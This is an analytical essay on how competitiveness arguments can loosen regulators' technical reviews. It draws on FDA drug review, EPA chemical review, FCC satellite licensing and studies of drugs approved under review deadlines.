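# How competitiveness arguments loosen technical review inside regulators, and what protects reviewers

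## What technical review is, and how a competitiveness argument can change it

In many industries a company needs a public body's permission before it can put a product into use. Drug makers need it before they sell a new medicine, chemical makers before they produce a new substance, satellite operators before they transmit, and power companies before they build a reactor. The permission rests on a technical review: the assessment by specialist staff of whether a product or system meets a legal standard of safety, effectiveness or non-interference. (Non-interference applies to radio, where a new transmitter must not drown out the others.)

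Governments and companies regularly use competitiveness arguments to press regulators to change their reviews, saying that a rival country or foreign firms will otherwise gain an advantage. Some of the resulting changes are sound, because rules stay in place after the hazards that prompted them are gone, and paperwork accumulates. Others raise the chance that a dangerous or useless product passes review. Outsiders can easily miss the difference, since "faster review" can mean that staff open the same file sooner or that they read less of it.

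### From application to approval

Drug review in the United States follows the usual sequence. The company that wants to sell a drug runs the trials and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines, along with its animal studies, manufacturing details and proposed label. FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, describes what happens next. The review team checks that the file is complete and can refuse it if it is not. The team then has 6 to 10 months to review it. Each specialist reviews one section in full, and a supervisor in the same discipline checks that work. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, altered or withheld data. A project manager assembles the individual reviews and the inspection report into an "action package", which becomes the record of the review. The team makes a recommendation, and a senior official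 decides.

The specialists do different jobs. According to FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, statisticians compare how a company ran its studies with the plan it wrote beforehand, toxicologists check the animal data for poisoning and harm to the fetus, and chemists check what the drug contains and how long it stays stable. Bugin's slides from the agency's Office of New Drugs, *What does FDA do during review?*, describe reviewers going back to the raw data, re-creating the company's analyses and running new ones where necessary. In Bugin's example team, the director of the clinical office or division signs the decision. Committees of outside experts sometimes advise but cannot decide. If FDA turns the drug down, it sends the company a letter with its reasons and suggestions for fixing the problems.

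The statute requires the team to find "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains that this finding is necessary but not sufficient. The benefits must also outweigh the risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Together these requirements make up the review standard, the evidence and margin of safety that an applicant must show before approval. Because much of the standard is written in terms that require judgement, an agency can change it substantially through guidance without any change to the statute.

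Chemical reviewers have less evidence to work with. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new substance. The EPA asks for the structure, the production volume, the expected human exposure and any existing test data. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code sets the rules for the decision. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it must act to prevent that risk. If it has too little information to judge, or expects substantial exposure, it must issue an order that bans or limits the substance while better information comes in. The company can go ahead without restrictions only if the agency finds that the substance is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. If the agency misses its deadline, the substance is not approved by default, and the agency refunds the fee and must still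 make a finding.

Congress also told the EPA to judge the risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". On a plain reading, that bars the agency from considering competitiveness in its risk finding. Anyone who wants foreign rivalry to count in chemical review has to change something else, such as the deadline, the number of staff or the guidance on how to interpret the data. Other regulators have no such restriction. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites to use radio frequencies, applies a much wider test of the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". In May 2025, the president directed the American reactor regulator to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

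Technical independence is reviewers' ability to reach and record a finding without pressure from the applicant or political superiors. A senior official may still overrule them, and sometimes should, since specialists can be wrong or too cautious. But if reviewers are independent, their finding is already in the file, in their own words, when the official decides. American drug law addresses this independence only briefly. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires guidance for drug reviewers on "lack of bias and conflict of interest", in the same sentence that requires guidance on promptness.

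### Five ways to loosen a review

A change loosens a review if it gives a better chance of passing to a product that would otherwise have failed or been sent back with questions. Reformers can loosen a review in five main ways, which they often combine.

1. The regulator requires less evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the FDA would by default ask for one main trial with supporting evidence, where it had traditionally relied on two.
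2. The regulator allows less time. The White House reform calls for a fixed 18-month deadline on applications to build and run a new reactor.
3. The decision moves from specialists to senior or political officials. Under the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, reviewers take their recommendation to a council whose standing voting members, as listed in FDA slides, are senior officials, although the drug centre keeps the final decision.
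4. The default changes from "prove it" to a presumption of approval, a rule under which the regulator grants an application unless the reviewer finds a stated reason to look further. The satellite rules in the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) set up what the commission calls a "default to yes" regime.
5. Someone else does the review. This is delegated review, in which the applicant's own staff, a contractor or another agency does the work on the regulator's behalf. In HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, plans a pilot in which hospitals and contract research firms would assess applications for first trials in people. The FDA would still decide.

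"Looser" is a neutral description, since a looser review may still be justified. The one-trial policy is an example. A drug with no effect has about a 2.5 percent chance of looking better than the comparison treatment in a single trial by luck alone, and 2.5 percent of that chance of doing so in two trials. Prasad and Makary, who then headed the FDA's biologics centre and the FDA itself, give these figures as 250 in 10,000 and 6 in 10,000. Dropping the second trial therefore makes a false approval (allowing something that the regulator should have refused or restricted) roughly forty times as likely for a worthless drug, if nothing else in the review stops it. They argue that other things now do, because companies seldom test inert substances, laboratory work often shows how a drug acts before any large trial begins, and two badly designed trials prove less than one good one. They add that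 reviewers with only one trial to read can examine it more closely. That is plausible, but it depends on how the agency uses the time it saves, which nobody could know on the day of the announcement.

The default in US drug law has changed over time. As Bugin recounts, American companies could sell medicines without any testing until 1938, the year after a liquid sulfa drug dissolved in a component of antifreeze killed more than 100 people. Under the 1938 law, companies had to notify the FDA and show that a drug was safe, and could then sell it unless the agency refused. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required the FDA to give positive approval before a drug could be sold. The default matters most when reviewers are overloaded, because pages they haven't read delay an applicant who needs positive approval but help one whose approval is presumed.

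### Changes that need not loosen anything

Many proposals justified by competitiveness leave the review standard unchanged. Moving an application up the queue changes who waits, but reviewers still do the same work on it. Shortening the review itself gives them less time to do that work, and agencies tend to promote the two changes together. On Bugin's sample timeline, the FDA acts on a priority application in month 8 instead of month 12, and the internal meetings also happen earlier. Hiring more staff shortens the wait without rushing reviewers, provided the new staff can do the job.

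Removing duplicate paperwork is usually harmless as well. The FCC now lets a satellite company attach one approved ownership form to several applications. Chemical law has long let a company skip submitting safety information that would duplicate what the EPA already holds on an equivalent substance. HHS's plan to have a single ethics board review a trial run at many hospitals is a harder case. At present dozens of boards may each read an identical document, and the department sees no corresponding benefit to the participants. It is probably right about most of those readings, but a second reader occasionally catches what the first one missed. Whether a duplicate is safe to remove therefore depends on whether it ever worked as a check.

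An agency can also speed up considerably before it changes its rules. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, credits the FCC's satellite staff with halving the approval backlog before the commission replaced its rulebook, though he thought this was not enough. The reduction suggests that part of the delay came from management rather than the standard, but a backlog count doesn't measure how carefully staff read the files.

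### The forms a competitiveness argument takes

The most common competitiveness argument is that the country is in a race with a rival. HHS notes that in 2021 China passed the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, and that in 2024 China registered more than 7,100 clinical trials, 39 percent of the global total. It repeats a national commission's warning that America could cede military and economic advantages to China within years. The FCC opens its satellite order by citing the need for "American space superiority".

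A second version of the argument is that regulatory review leads firms to introduce products abroad. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *EPA's New Chemicals Program Stifling U.S. Innovation* that 70 percent of the companies it surveyed had decided to introduce new chemicals outside the United States because of trouble with EPA review. The respondents account for nearly a fifth of American chemical sales, so this is not a fringe complaint. But the association surveyed its own members, who gain from quicker approvals, and it asked about their decisions rather than counting actual launches.

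Sometimes the argument is that patients or customers will wait while a product reaches other markets first. HHS notes that more than half of all new drugs now launch first in the United States, and presents that lead as something the country could lose.

All of these claims can be true even if the review itself is not to blame. A company may start a first trial in people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, a wait that HHS calls comparable to those in China and Australia. HHS itself reports that ethics approval and contract negotiations can then take up to 13 more months. Much of the remaining delay comes before the application, partly because companies misread the requirements and produce data that the FDA does not need at that stage. Cutting the 30 days would save very little time. To its credit, the department puts much of its effort into explaining the requirements, though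 it also wants fewer animal studies, which would change the evidence itself. It also concedes that some of China's speed in gene and cell therapy comes with "tradeoffs around oversight and quality control".

### A test for individual cases

Since officials give many reasons for what they do, a case needs three things before it counts as an example of competitiveness loosening a review:

- Someone made the competitiveness argument on the record, in a law, an order, a hearing or an official document.
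- A criterion or a procedure changed.
- There is evidence that the argument caused the change.

The one-trial policy shows why it matters to ask for causal evidence. The competitiveness argument is on the record. When HHS launched its campaign in June 2026 to bring clinical research back from overseas, it listed the FDA's one-trial guidance among the steps. The stated default also changed, but this was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. The law has allowed approval on one trial with supporting evidence since 1997, most cancer approvals already rested on a single trial, and the guidance is a non-binding draft.

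The case does not establish that a competitiveness argument caused the policy. Prasad and Makary had announced it four months earlier, citing a better understanding of biology, the 30 to 150 million dollars that a pivotal trial can cost, and the years it can take. They did not mention China or any other rival. Perhaps they had competition in mind and left it out, or perhaps the department later presented an existing reform as a competitiveness measure because that theme was popular. The published documents are consistent with both explanations. Internal drafts, sworn testimony, or an account of who asked for the change might show which is right. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Those concerns are a reason to examine the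 process, but they do not show why the agency adopted the policy.

Whether a change did harm is a separate question, which three kinds of evidence can help answer. Theoretical models can show when a looser review should be worthwhile, given how much harm each kind of mistake does, but not whether a particular agency fits their assumptions. Statistics on what happens after approval, such as withdrawals and new safety warnings, are good evidence of average outcomes but weak evidence where the products approved quickly already differed from the rest. The case record is usually the best evidence of cause, because memos, rules and court filings have dates and authors, but a single case doesn't show how common such cases are.

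Accident investigators can reconstruct a failed review in great detail, but because they start from a failure, they never examine the loosened reviews after which nothing went wrong. Staff surveys and audits can detect pressure that the official file doesn't record, though aggrieved employees may be more likely to answer a survey. The evidence is thinnest for AI evaluators, the public or private bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour. Because their history is short, researchers can for now mostly just describe whom they answer to, what access the companies give them, and what they publish.

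## Theory: when a looser review is justified and when it goes wrong

### The case for loosening

A regulator can make a mistake by allowing a bad product, or by refusing or delaying a good one. Since the 1970s some economists have argued that agencies worry too little about the second mistake, called false rejection. Doctors can often identify the people a drug has injured, but when a useful drug arrives three years late, patients die of their disease in the meantime and few people connect those deaths with the agency. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on an economics blog, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that it biases decisions towards delay.

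Politicians have reinforced the bias. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes an FDA commissioner of the time who could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. Hearings that attacked approvals were so frequent that the agency had not tried to count them.

In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this caution by studying the 1962 drug amendments, which made companies prove that a drug works. As Seidman explains, Peltzman first estimated how much money patients had wasted on useless drugs before the law. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned better. But demand was much the same four years after launch, so Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year, but that they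 lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from fewer new drugs and less information about them, plus $50 million from weaker competition. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he likened the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

The estimate of waste is the weakest part. Unless doctors can tell whether a drug works, steady demand for it doesn't show that it does, and a doctor who treats a few dozen patients without a comparison group usually can't tell. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. The FDA objected that the fall in new drugs had begun before 1962, but Peltzman had allowed for that by modelling new drugs as a response to growth in demand. More generally, Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*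 that most claims that regulation deterred new products lack a sound comparison with what would have happened otherwise, because regulators don't hand out strict and lenient treatment at random.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, avoided some of this trouble by comparing actual drugs. He listed the medicines introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and found the United States well behind, a gap known as the "drug lag". He judged from the medical evidence that most of the missing drugs should have been available. The FDA eventually conceded part of the argument, and in 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier statements on the lag. Agency staff told Seidman that one official who deeply distrusted drug companies had been able to block heart drugs, and that the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. By 1974 managers had begun to clear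 the bottlenecks, and Wardell testified to a marked improvement, although the legal standard of proof had not changed.

The pandemic provided a much larger example. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022), the paper behind the blog post, finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary puts the cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone. Mulligan also points out that many people who can't get an approved treatment turn to remedies outside the FDA's authority, which nobody has had to prove safe or effective.

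### How much risk an approval should carry

Suppose a reviewer has read the file and puts the chance that the product is harmful at *p*. If the product is safe, approving it brings a benefit *B*. If it is harmful, approving it brings a net loss *H*. Refusing it brings neither. The expected value of approval is then

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

and the reviewer should approve when this is zero or more. Rearranging gives the limit:

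*p* ≤ *B* / (*B* + *H*)

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the limit is 1/10, or 10 percent. At that point, nine safe products with a benefit of 1 each offset one harmful product with a harm of 9.

Doctors use the same reasoning when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that probability as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*). With the numbers above, it is 90 percent. This restates the approval rule in terms of safety, with the reviewer having to be at least 90 percent sure that the product is safe.

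Because *B* and *H* differ between products, a single limit will be too strict for some and too loose for others. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) estimates the best error rate for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. It uses data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a useful one, then finds the trial design with the lowest expected harm. Trials usually allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug passes. The best rate was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer.

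This is a good argument for loosening some reviews, and it doesn't depend on competition from abroad. But it assumes that the mix of drugs companies submit would stay the same. If an easier test led companies to submit weaker drugs, the best error rates would be lower than these.

A competitiveness argument adds a second benefit of approval, *C*, such as a domestic firm's lead over a foreign one. Suppose this benefit arrives whether or not the product is safe. The limit becomes (*B* + *C*) / (*B* + *H*). With *C* = 1 it is 2/10, or 20 percent, so the reviewer may approve a product twice as likely to be harmful as before. At the new limit, the people who use the product lose 1 on average (a gain of 0.8 against a loss of 1.8), which *C* exactly offsets. If *C* reached 9, the limit would be 100 percent, and the rule would allow a product known to be harmful.

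Assuming that the benefit arrives regardless of safety is generous. If the country gains its lead only when the product turns out to be safe, *C* belongs with *B*, and the limit is 2/11, or about 18 percent.

### Who should set the extra term

Mulligan's point about untested remedies has the same mathematical form. If refusing to approve a vaccine leads people to use substitutes that cause an average harm of 1, approval avoids that harm whether or not the vaccine is safe, and the limit again rises to 20 percent. Few people would object to a medical reviewer counting this harm, because it is medical, it falls on the same patients, and a specialist can look for evidence of it.

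A toxicology file does not show how much the country gains if a drug goes on sale before a Chinese rival. This competitiveness benefit goes mainly to shareholders, workers and the treasury, while the extra risk from a looser review falls on patients or people who live near a facility. If reviewers could count the benefit case by case, every applicant would claim it, and reviewers would have no data to reject the claim. They might also count it twice, by giving an application the benefit of the doubt after Congress had already shortened the deadline for the same reason.

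*Forrest, Lodge and colleagues* describe a case in which a similar consideration came in without any such authority.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026), a review of the research, describes how the director of the FDA's drug centre overruled the scientific team in 2016 and approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The director cited a concern that refusal could threaten the manufacturer's finances.

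The legislature is better placed to set *C*. Seidman likewise thought that Congress, not the agency, should decide the wider trade-off between safety and new drugs. The chemical statute in effect sets *C* at zero for the EPA's risk finding, but for reactors the instruction to count economic benefits came from the president.

One objection is that reviewers already make value judgements. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* treats how much uncertainty to accept about a drug as a matter of preference, with no scientific answer. *B*, *H* and *C* all depend on preference in this way, and no legislature can set all three for every product. But it can set *C* for a class of products, cap it, and require reviewers to write down their estimate of *p* before anyone adds *C*. Later readers can then tell whether an approval rested on the evidence or on *C*.

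### What haste does

People can read and dispute a decision to raise the limit. But hurried reviewers miss things, so haste can let through more harmful products even when the limit hasn't changed. The table shows the results for 1,000 applications under three versions of a review. In each version, reviewers approve 90 percent of the safe products, and each safe approval scores 1 while each harmful one scores −9.

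| | Careful review | Hasty review | Hasty review, weaker applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applications | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Share of harmful applications caught | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Safe products approved | 720 | 720 | 630 |
| Harmful products approved | 20 | 50 | 75 |
| Harmful share of approvals | 2.7% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Net benefit | 540 | 270 | −45 |

Hasty review raises the share of approvals that are harmful from 2.7 to 6.5 percent. Both figures are below the 10 percent limit, so an official who checked only the average would not notice that the review had lost half its value. The last column shows a possible case in which companies respond to the easier review by submitting weaker products, and the approvals do more harm than good.

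The table leaves out the value of speed. If each product approved by the hasty review gained at least 0.35 from arriving earlier, a little over a third of the benefit of a safe product, the hasty review in the second column would do at least as well as the careful one. A gain that large is easy to believe for a vaccine in a pandemic, but not for the sixth drug in a crowded class.

An agency can also loosen a review through its starting assumptions. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, explain that a company using substantial prior evidence may replace the usual limit on false positives with other criteria, such as the balance of risks and benefits. They welcome the change but warn that a company could choose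 favourable starting assumptions.

In the example above, someone who assumed that only 5 percent of applications were harmful, when the true share was 20 percent, would calculate that a review catching half of the harmful ones left a harmful share of 2.8 percent among approved applications. Gelman and his co-authors want companies to state the assumption clearly and let readers see how much it affects the result.

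### Capture

So far, this section has assumed that reviewers are trying to reach the right answer. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that agencies mostly serve the industries they regulate. Others call this "regulatory capture", a phrase Stigler's article never used, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. ProMarket (2021) explains how this happens. Producers have a lot at stake, so they learn which officials matter to them. They are also few enough to organise, which lets them lobby, pay for campaigns and offer officials jobs later. Each consumer has little at stake and no reason to follow the subject.

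A competitiveness argument is useful in a captured agency because it lets a company present its own interest as the nation's. But capture does not necessarily loosen review. In Stigler's theory, established firms want barriers against newcomers, and a long review can be such a barrier, since an established drug maker can survive one that would bankrupt a start-up. His theory therefore fits faster review for selected companies better than a general loosening that helps their challengers.

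Quicker approvals for big firms don't prove that a regulator has been captured. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator with no bias towards any company and finds that large, established firms still get quicker approvals. They submit more products, so officials know them better and need less time to judge the next one. This can hold even for a firm whose safety record is somewhat worse than average.

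The data are mixed. Among the 15 studies that Forrest and his co-authors found, an early one by Mary Olson reported that larger firms got faster reviews. Her later work found that this advantage shrank after companies began paying fees towards FDA review in 1992. Carpenter's studies found that company characteristics had little or no influence.

Better evidence of capture would be a finding that changed after a meeting with the company even though the file contained no new data, or a favour that went only to firms that had lobbied.

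### Reputation, and when to stop learning

In Carpenter's account, officials want to protect their agency's reputation for keeping people safe. They can recall a bad drug, but the damage to that reputation remains, so he treats approval as irreversible. Officials must therefore decide when they have learned enough about a drug to approve it.

In the model, trial results arrive over time and reflect both the drug's true danger and chance. The officials begin with a rough estimate and revise it as results come in. If *s* is their initial uncertainty (measured as a variance) and σ² is the amount of noise in the data, their uncertainty after *t* periods is

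1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²)

When *s* and σ² both equal 1, uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/2 after the first period, to 1/3 after the second and to 1/4 after the third, so regulators learn less in each further period. They approve once the payoff from approval exceeds both the expected damage and the value of what they could still learn by waiting.

The simple rule of approving a drug if its estimated risk is under the limit applies when reviewers must decide on the evidence they have. When they can ask for more, it may be right to delay approval even if the estimated risk is already under the limit. Waiting also draws complaints from patients and companies, and officials approve sooner where this political pressure is stronger.

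This theory predicts that approvals in the first days of a review should be rare. It also predicts that drugs for diseases with organised patients should move faster, and that the first drug for a disease should move faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better. Forrest and his co-authors report that Carpenter's statistical studies support the last two predictions, and that reviews were shorter where advocacy groups were wealthier and the press paid more attention. But Carpenter led five of the 15 studies they found, so there is less independent confirmation than there would be from 15 separate teams. Officials are also not always cautious. A study covering 2010 to 2015 found that when the FDA departed from its outside advisers, it usually refused a drug they had supported, but another covering 2010 to 2021 found that it approved drugs more often than the advisers recommended,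 particularly after negative votes.

On this account, a competitiveness argument could loosen a review without any change in the rules. If newspapers and legislators began to blame officials for losing ground to China, delay would damage the agency's standing more. Deadlines already work partly this way. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that the main penalty for missing a deadline is criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups.

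Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, add a deadline to the model by giving the regulator a bonus for approving before a set date. The bonus lowers the evidence officials require until the date passes, when the requirement jumps back up. Approvals come sooner, and the chance of a false approval rises or at best stays the same. In the simulations, small bonuses hardly changed the error rate, but it climbed steeply over a narrow range of larger ones. A politician who tried a mild deadline and saw no harm could therefore wrongly conclude that a harsher one would also be safe.

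In the model, an agency is rewarded only for approving a drug, but the FDA can also meet a real deadline by refusing one. The model therefore fits best where an agency's critics count approvals. The lower requirement also lets through some good drugs that would otherwise have waited, so more false approvals do not by themselves prove that a deadline does net harm. The model implies a visible gap in approvals just after the deadline, and Carpenter's statistical work on deadlines looks for related effects in FDA records.

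### Measured and unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. If employees have limited time and attention, a stronger reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on what the test leaves out. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary or give the two kinds of work to different people.

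A regulator's review times and approvals are easy to count, but nobody can directly count the harmful products that a reviewer would have caught with another week's reading. In the table, moving from careful to hasty review raises total approvals from 740 to 770, which would look like progress in an annual report.

The problem is worse for an agency with a dual mandate, a legal or official duty to promote an industry as well as to judge its products. A minister can point to the launches, factories and exports that promotion produces, but successful review mostly prevents accidents, which is harder to see. Even officials who care about both duties may therefore drift towards promotion, which is an argument for giving the duties to separate bodies. Surveys and audits provide some evidence on whether this drift happens.

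If Holmström and Milgrom's analysis applies, a new speed target should reduce the work that nobody counts, such as re-running a company's analysis or asking it a difficult question. An agency could check by giving a second team a random sample of files finished before and after the target, without telling them which are which. If the team did not find more missed problems in the later files than in the earlier ones, the theory would have failed for that agency.

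Extra staff can weaken the trade-off. Carpenter and his co-authors estimated in 2003 that every 100 additional FDA staff cut approval times by 3.3 months. Olson found in 2004 that user fees had cut review times by 34 percent beyond what the added resources could explain, which suggests the fees also changed how people worked. Neither result shows whether the reviews got worse.

### Rival jurisdictions

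People who argue from competitiveness usually assume that strict rules drive business away. Governments may then loosen their rules one after another to win it back, in a race to the bottom. David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), showed that competition can also raise standards. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Its market was too big for carmakers to give up, so they built cars that met its rules. Having paid for the cleaner technology, they had less reason to resist the same rules elsewhere. National standards later moved towards California's.

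The competitive pressure to loosen a rule depends largely on whether the rule governs where a company works or where it sells. A company can move a laboratory or an early trial to another country and still sell its product at home, so rules about location are under pressure to loosen. It can't escape a rule about sales by moving, because foreign and domestic firms must both meet it to reach the same customers. HHS's complaint that first trials in people are shifting to China is about location, and the pressure is plausible. The FDA's requirement for evidence before a drug goes on sale is a rule about sales, so lowering it helps a Chinese applicant as much as an American one, unless the agency favours one over the other.

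Vogel's account is easier to check than the others because laws and launches have dates. Researchers can see whether companies moved after a rival loosened its rules, and whether smaller countries copied the strict market or the lax one.

Defenders of strict review add that a trusted regulator is itself a competitive asset. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) gives this argument a theoretical basis. In its model, neither the company nor the regulator knows exactly how good a product is, and the regulator has a higher standard than the company and can veto the product. To avoid a veto, the company runs experiments it would otherwise have skipped. These leave buyers less uncertain, so they try new products more readily and switch to better ones sooner. This can happen even if the review makes products little or no safer. But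 the model omits some of the drawbacks of review, and it cannot show how much confidence a particular loosening would destroy. Signs of lost confidence would be doctors taking up newly approved drugs more slowly, insurers asking for their own evidence, or foreign regulators ceasing to rely on the agency's decisions.

Suppose that a safe approval brings a competitiveness gain of 1, and that a harmful one causes the industry a loss of 4 through reduced trust. Under the approval rule, the limit is then 2/15, or about 13 percent, rather than the 20 percent that the original argument seemed to justify. A loss of 9 would bring it back to 10 percent. Individual companies have little reason to include this loss when they ask for faster approval, because the company that gets it keeps the gain but shares the damage to trust with every other firm in the industry.

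## Follow-up studies of drugs approved under deadlines or on early evidence

### How American drug review got its deadlines

In 1991 the President's Council on Competitiveness, a White House body chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle, set out to change how the FDA reviewed new drugs. The council existed "to maintain and improve America's competitiveness", and its first listed goal was to reduce the burden of regulation on business. Quayle complained of a drug lag. According to Pink Sheet's *VP Quayle Says US Suffers from Lengthier Drug Reviews*, he calculated that a group of new medicines had been on sale for an average of six years in the country that first approved them before Americans could buy them. He also promised that the government would not sacrifice safety.

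Later that year the council proposed 11 reforms. Some, such as better management at the FDA, did not affect the review standard, but others did. BioWorld reported that private laboratories or university medical centres would review entire applications for allergy drugs, painkillers, anti-inflammatory drugs and antibiotics, and the FDA would only check the contractor's findings and decide. Local ethics boards could clear first trials in people. The agency would also rely more on surrogate markers, which are measurements used in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival.

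The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, told BioWorld that all the reforms were good ideas. Many of his staff disagreed. The Pink Sheet ran an article titled *Outside Review of NDAs Is Opposed by 81% of FDA Medical Officers* (an NDA is an application to sell a new drug). Grant Williams, who reviewed cancer drugs, wrote to Quayle that applications had contained many dangers that neither the investigators nor the ethics boards had foreseen. In a passage that the Pink Sheet printed, Williams warned that letting those boards clear first trials posed "a real danger to the lives of patients". Reviewers had jobs to protect, so the 81 percent proves little by itself. Williams's claim about unforeseen dangers carries more weight, because anyone with access to the files could have checked it.

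In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the changes and credited the council. He said the changes would get promising drugs to people with cancer, AIDS or Alzheimer's disease earlier, and would make American drug companies "more competitive" by letting them cut years off development (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). The administration wanted to reduce the average time to bring a drug to market by about 40 percent.

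Congress was less friendly to the plan for outside reviewers. On October 1 the House Government Operations Committee voted 24 to 14 for a report, *A Prescription for Harm*, that called for delaying the plan, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA "External Review" Program Delay Will Be Recommended*. Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Rips Plan to Alter Drug Approval System* (1992) quotes the report's charge that the proposals looked much like a "wish list" that drug companies had given the council at a secret meeting. Democrats controlled the committee and a presidential election was a month away, so the report's language should be read with some caution.

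Four weeks later the Prescription Drug User Fee Act became law. Unlike the council's approach, it kept review inside the agency and charged companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA would act on applications by set deadlines. AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from a federal health research agency, lists these deadlines as 6 months for priority drugs (those the FDA considers a therapeutic advance) and 12 months, later cut to 10, for others.

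KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted that no law obliges the FDA to meet the dates, but the agency had promised to meet them for nine applications in ten. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that missing this target could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff. By 2006 fees supplied 42.5 percent of the drug centre's budget, according to the National Academies. Its committee found that the added staff were used largely to shorten reviews. The median review took 26.6 months before the law and 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

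It is harder to say whether the competitiveness argument produced the fee law. The council's reforms and the law came in the same year, and both aimed for speed. But Carpenter and his co-authors describe the law as a bargain between the FDA, Congress and interest groups, and AIDS patients wanted faster approvals regardless of how American industry fared. An earlier National Academies study of the drug industry's competitive position listed FDA reforms among its options, but noted that others proposed the same reforms purely to help patients.

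Follow-up studies can test whether a deadline changed the agency's decisions, but not whether it was adopted to beat foreign rivals or to help people with AIDS. They compare drugs by when the agency approved them and on what evidence, and a deadline falls on the same day whatever the motive for it.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. Among priority drugs under the new law, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the law there was no peak at six months. For other drugs, the peak came in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months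 and moved to month 10 when the deadline did, although the drop after month 10 was small enough to be chance. It is hard to think of anything except the deadline that would have moved the peak.

There is more dispute about whether the hurried approvals were worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted later safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. The drugs approved near the deadline did worse. The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the journal but said the agency's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains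 Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

According to Fierce Healthcare's report of the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others (about 11). At the lower rate, the first group would have had 4 or 5 such drugs, so the finding rests on 8 or 9 extra drugs. With so few drugs, a few wrong approval dates could make a real difference, and the FDA was right to press the issue of wrong dates.

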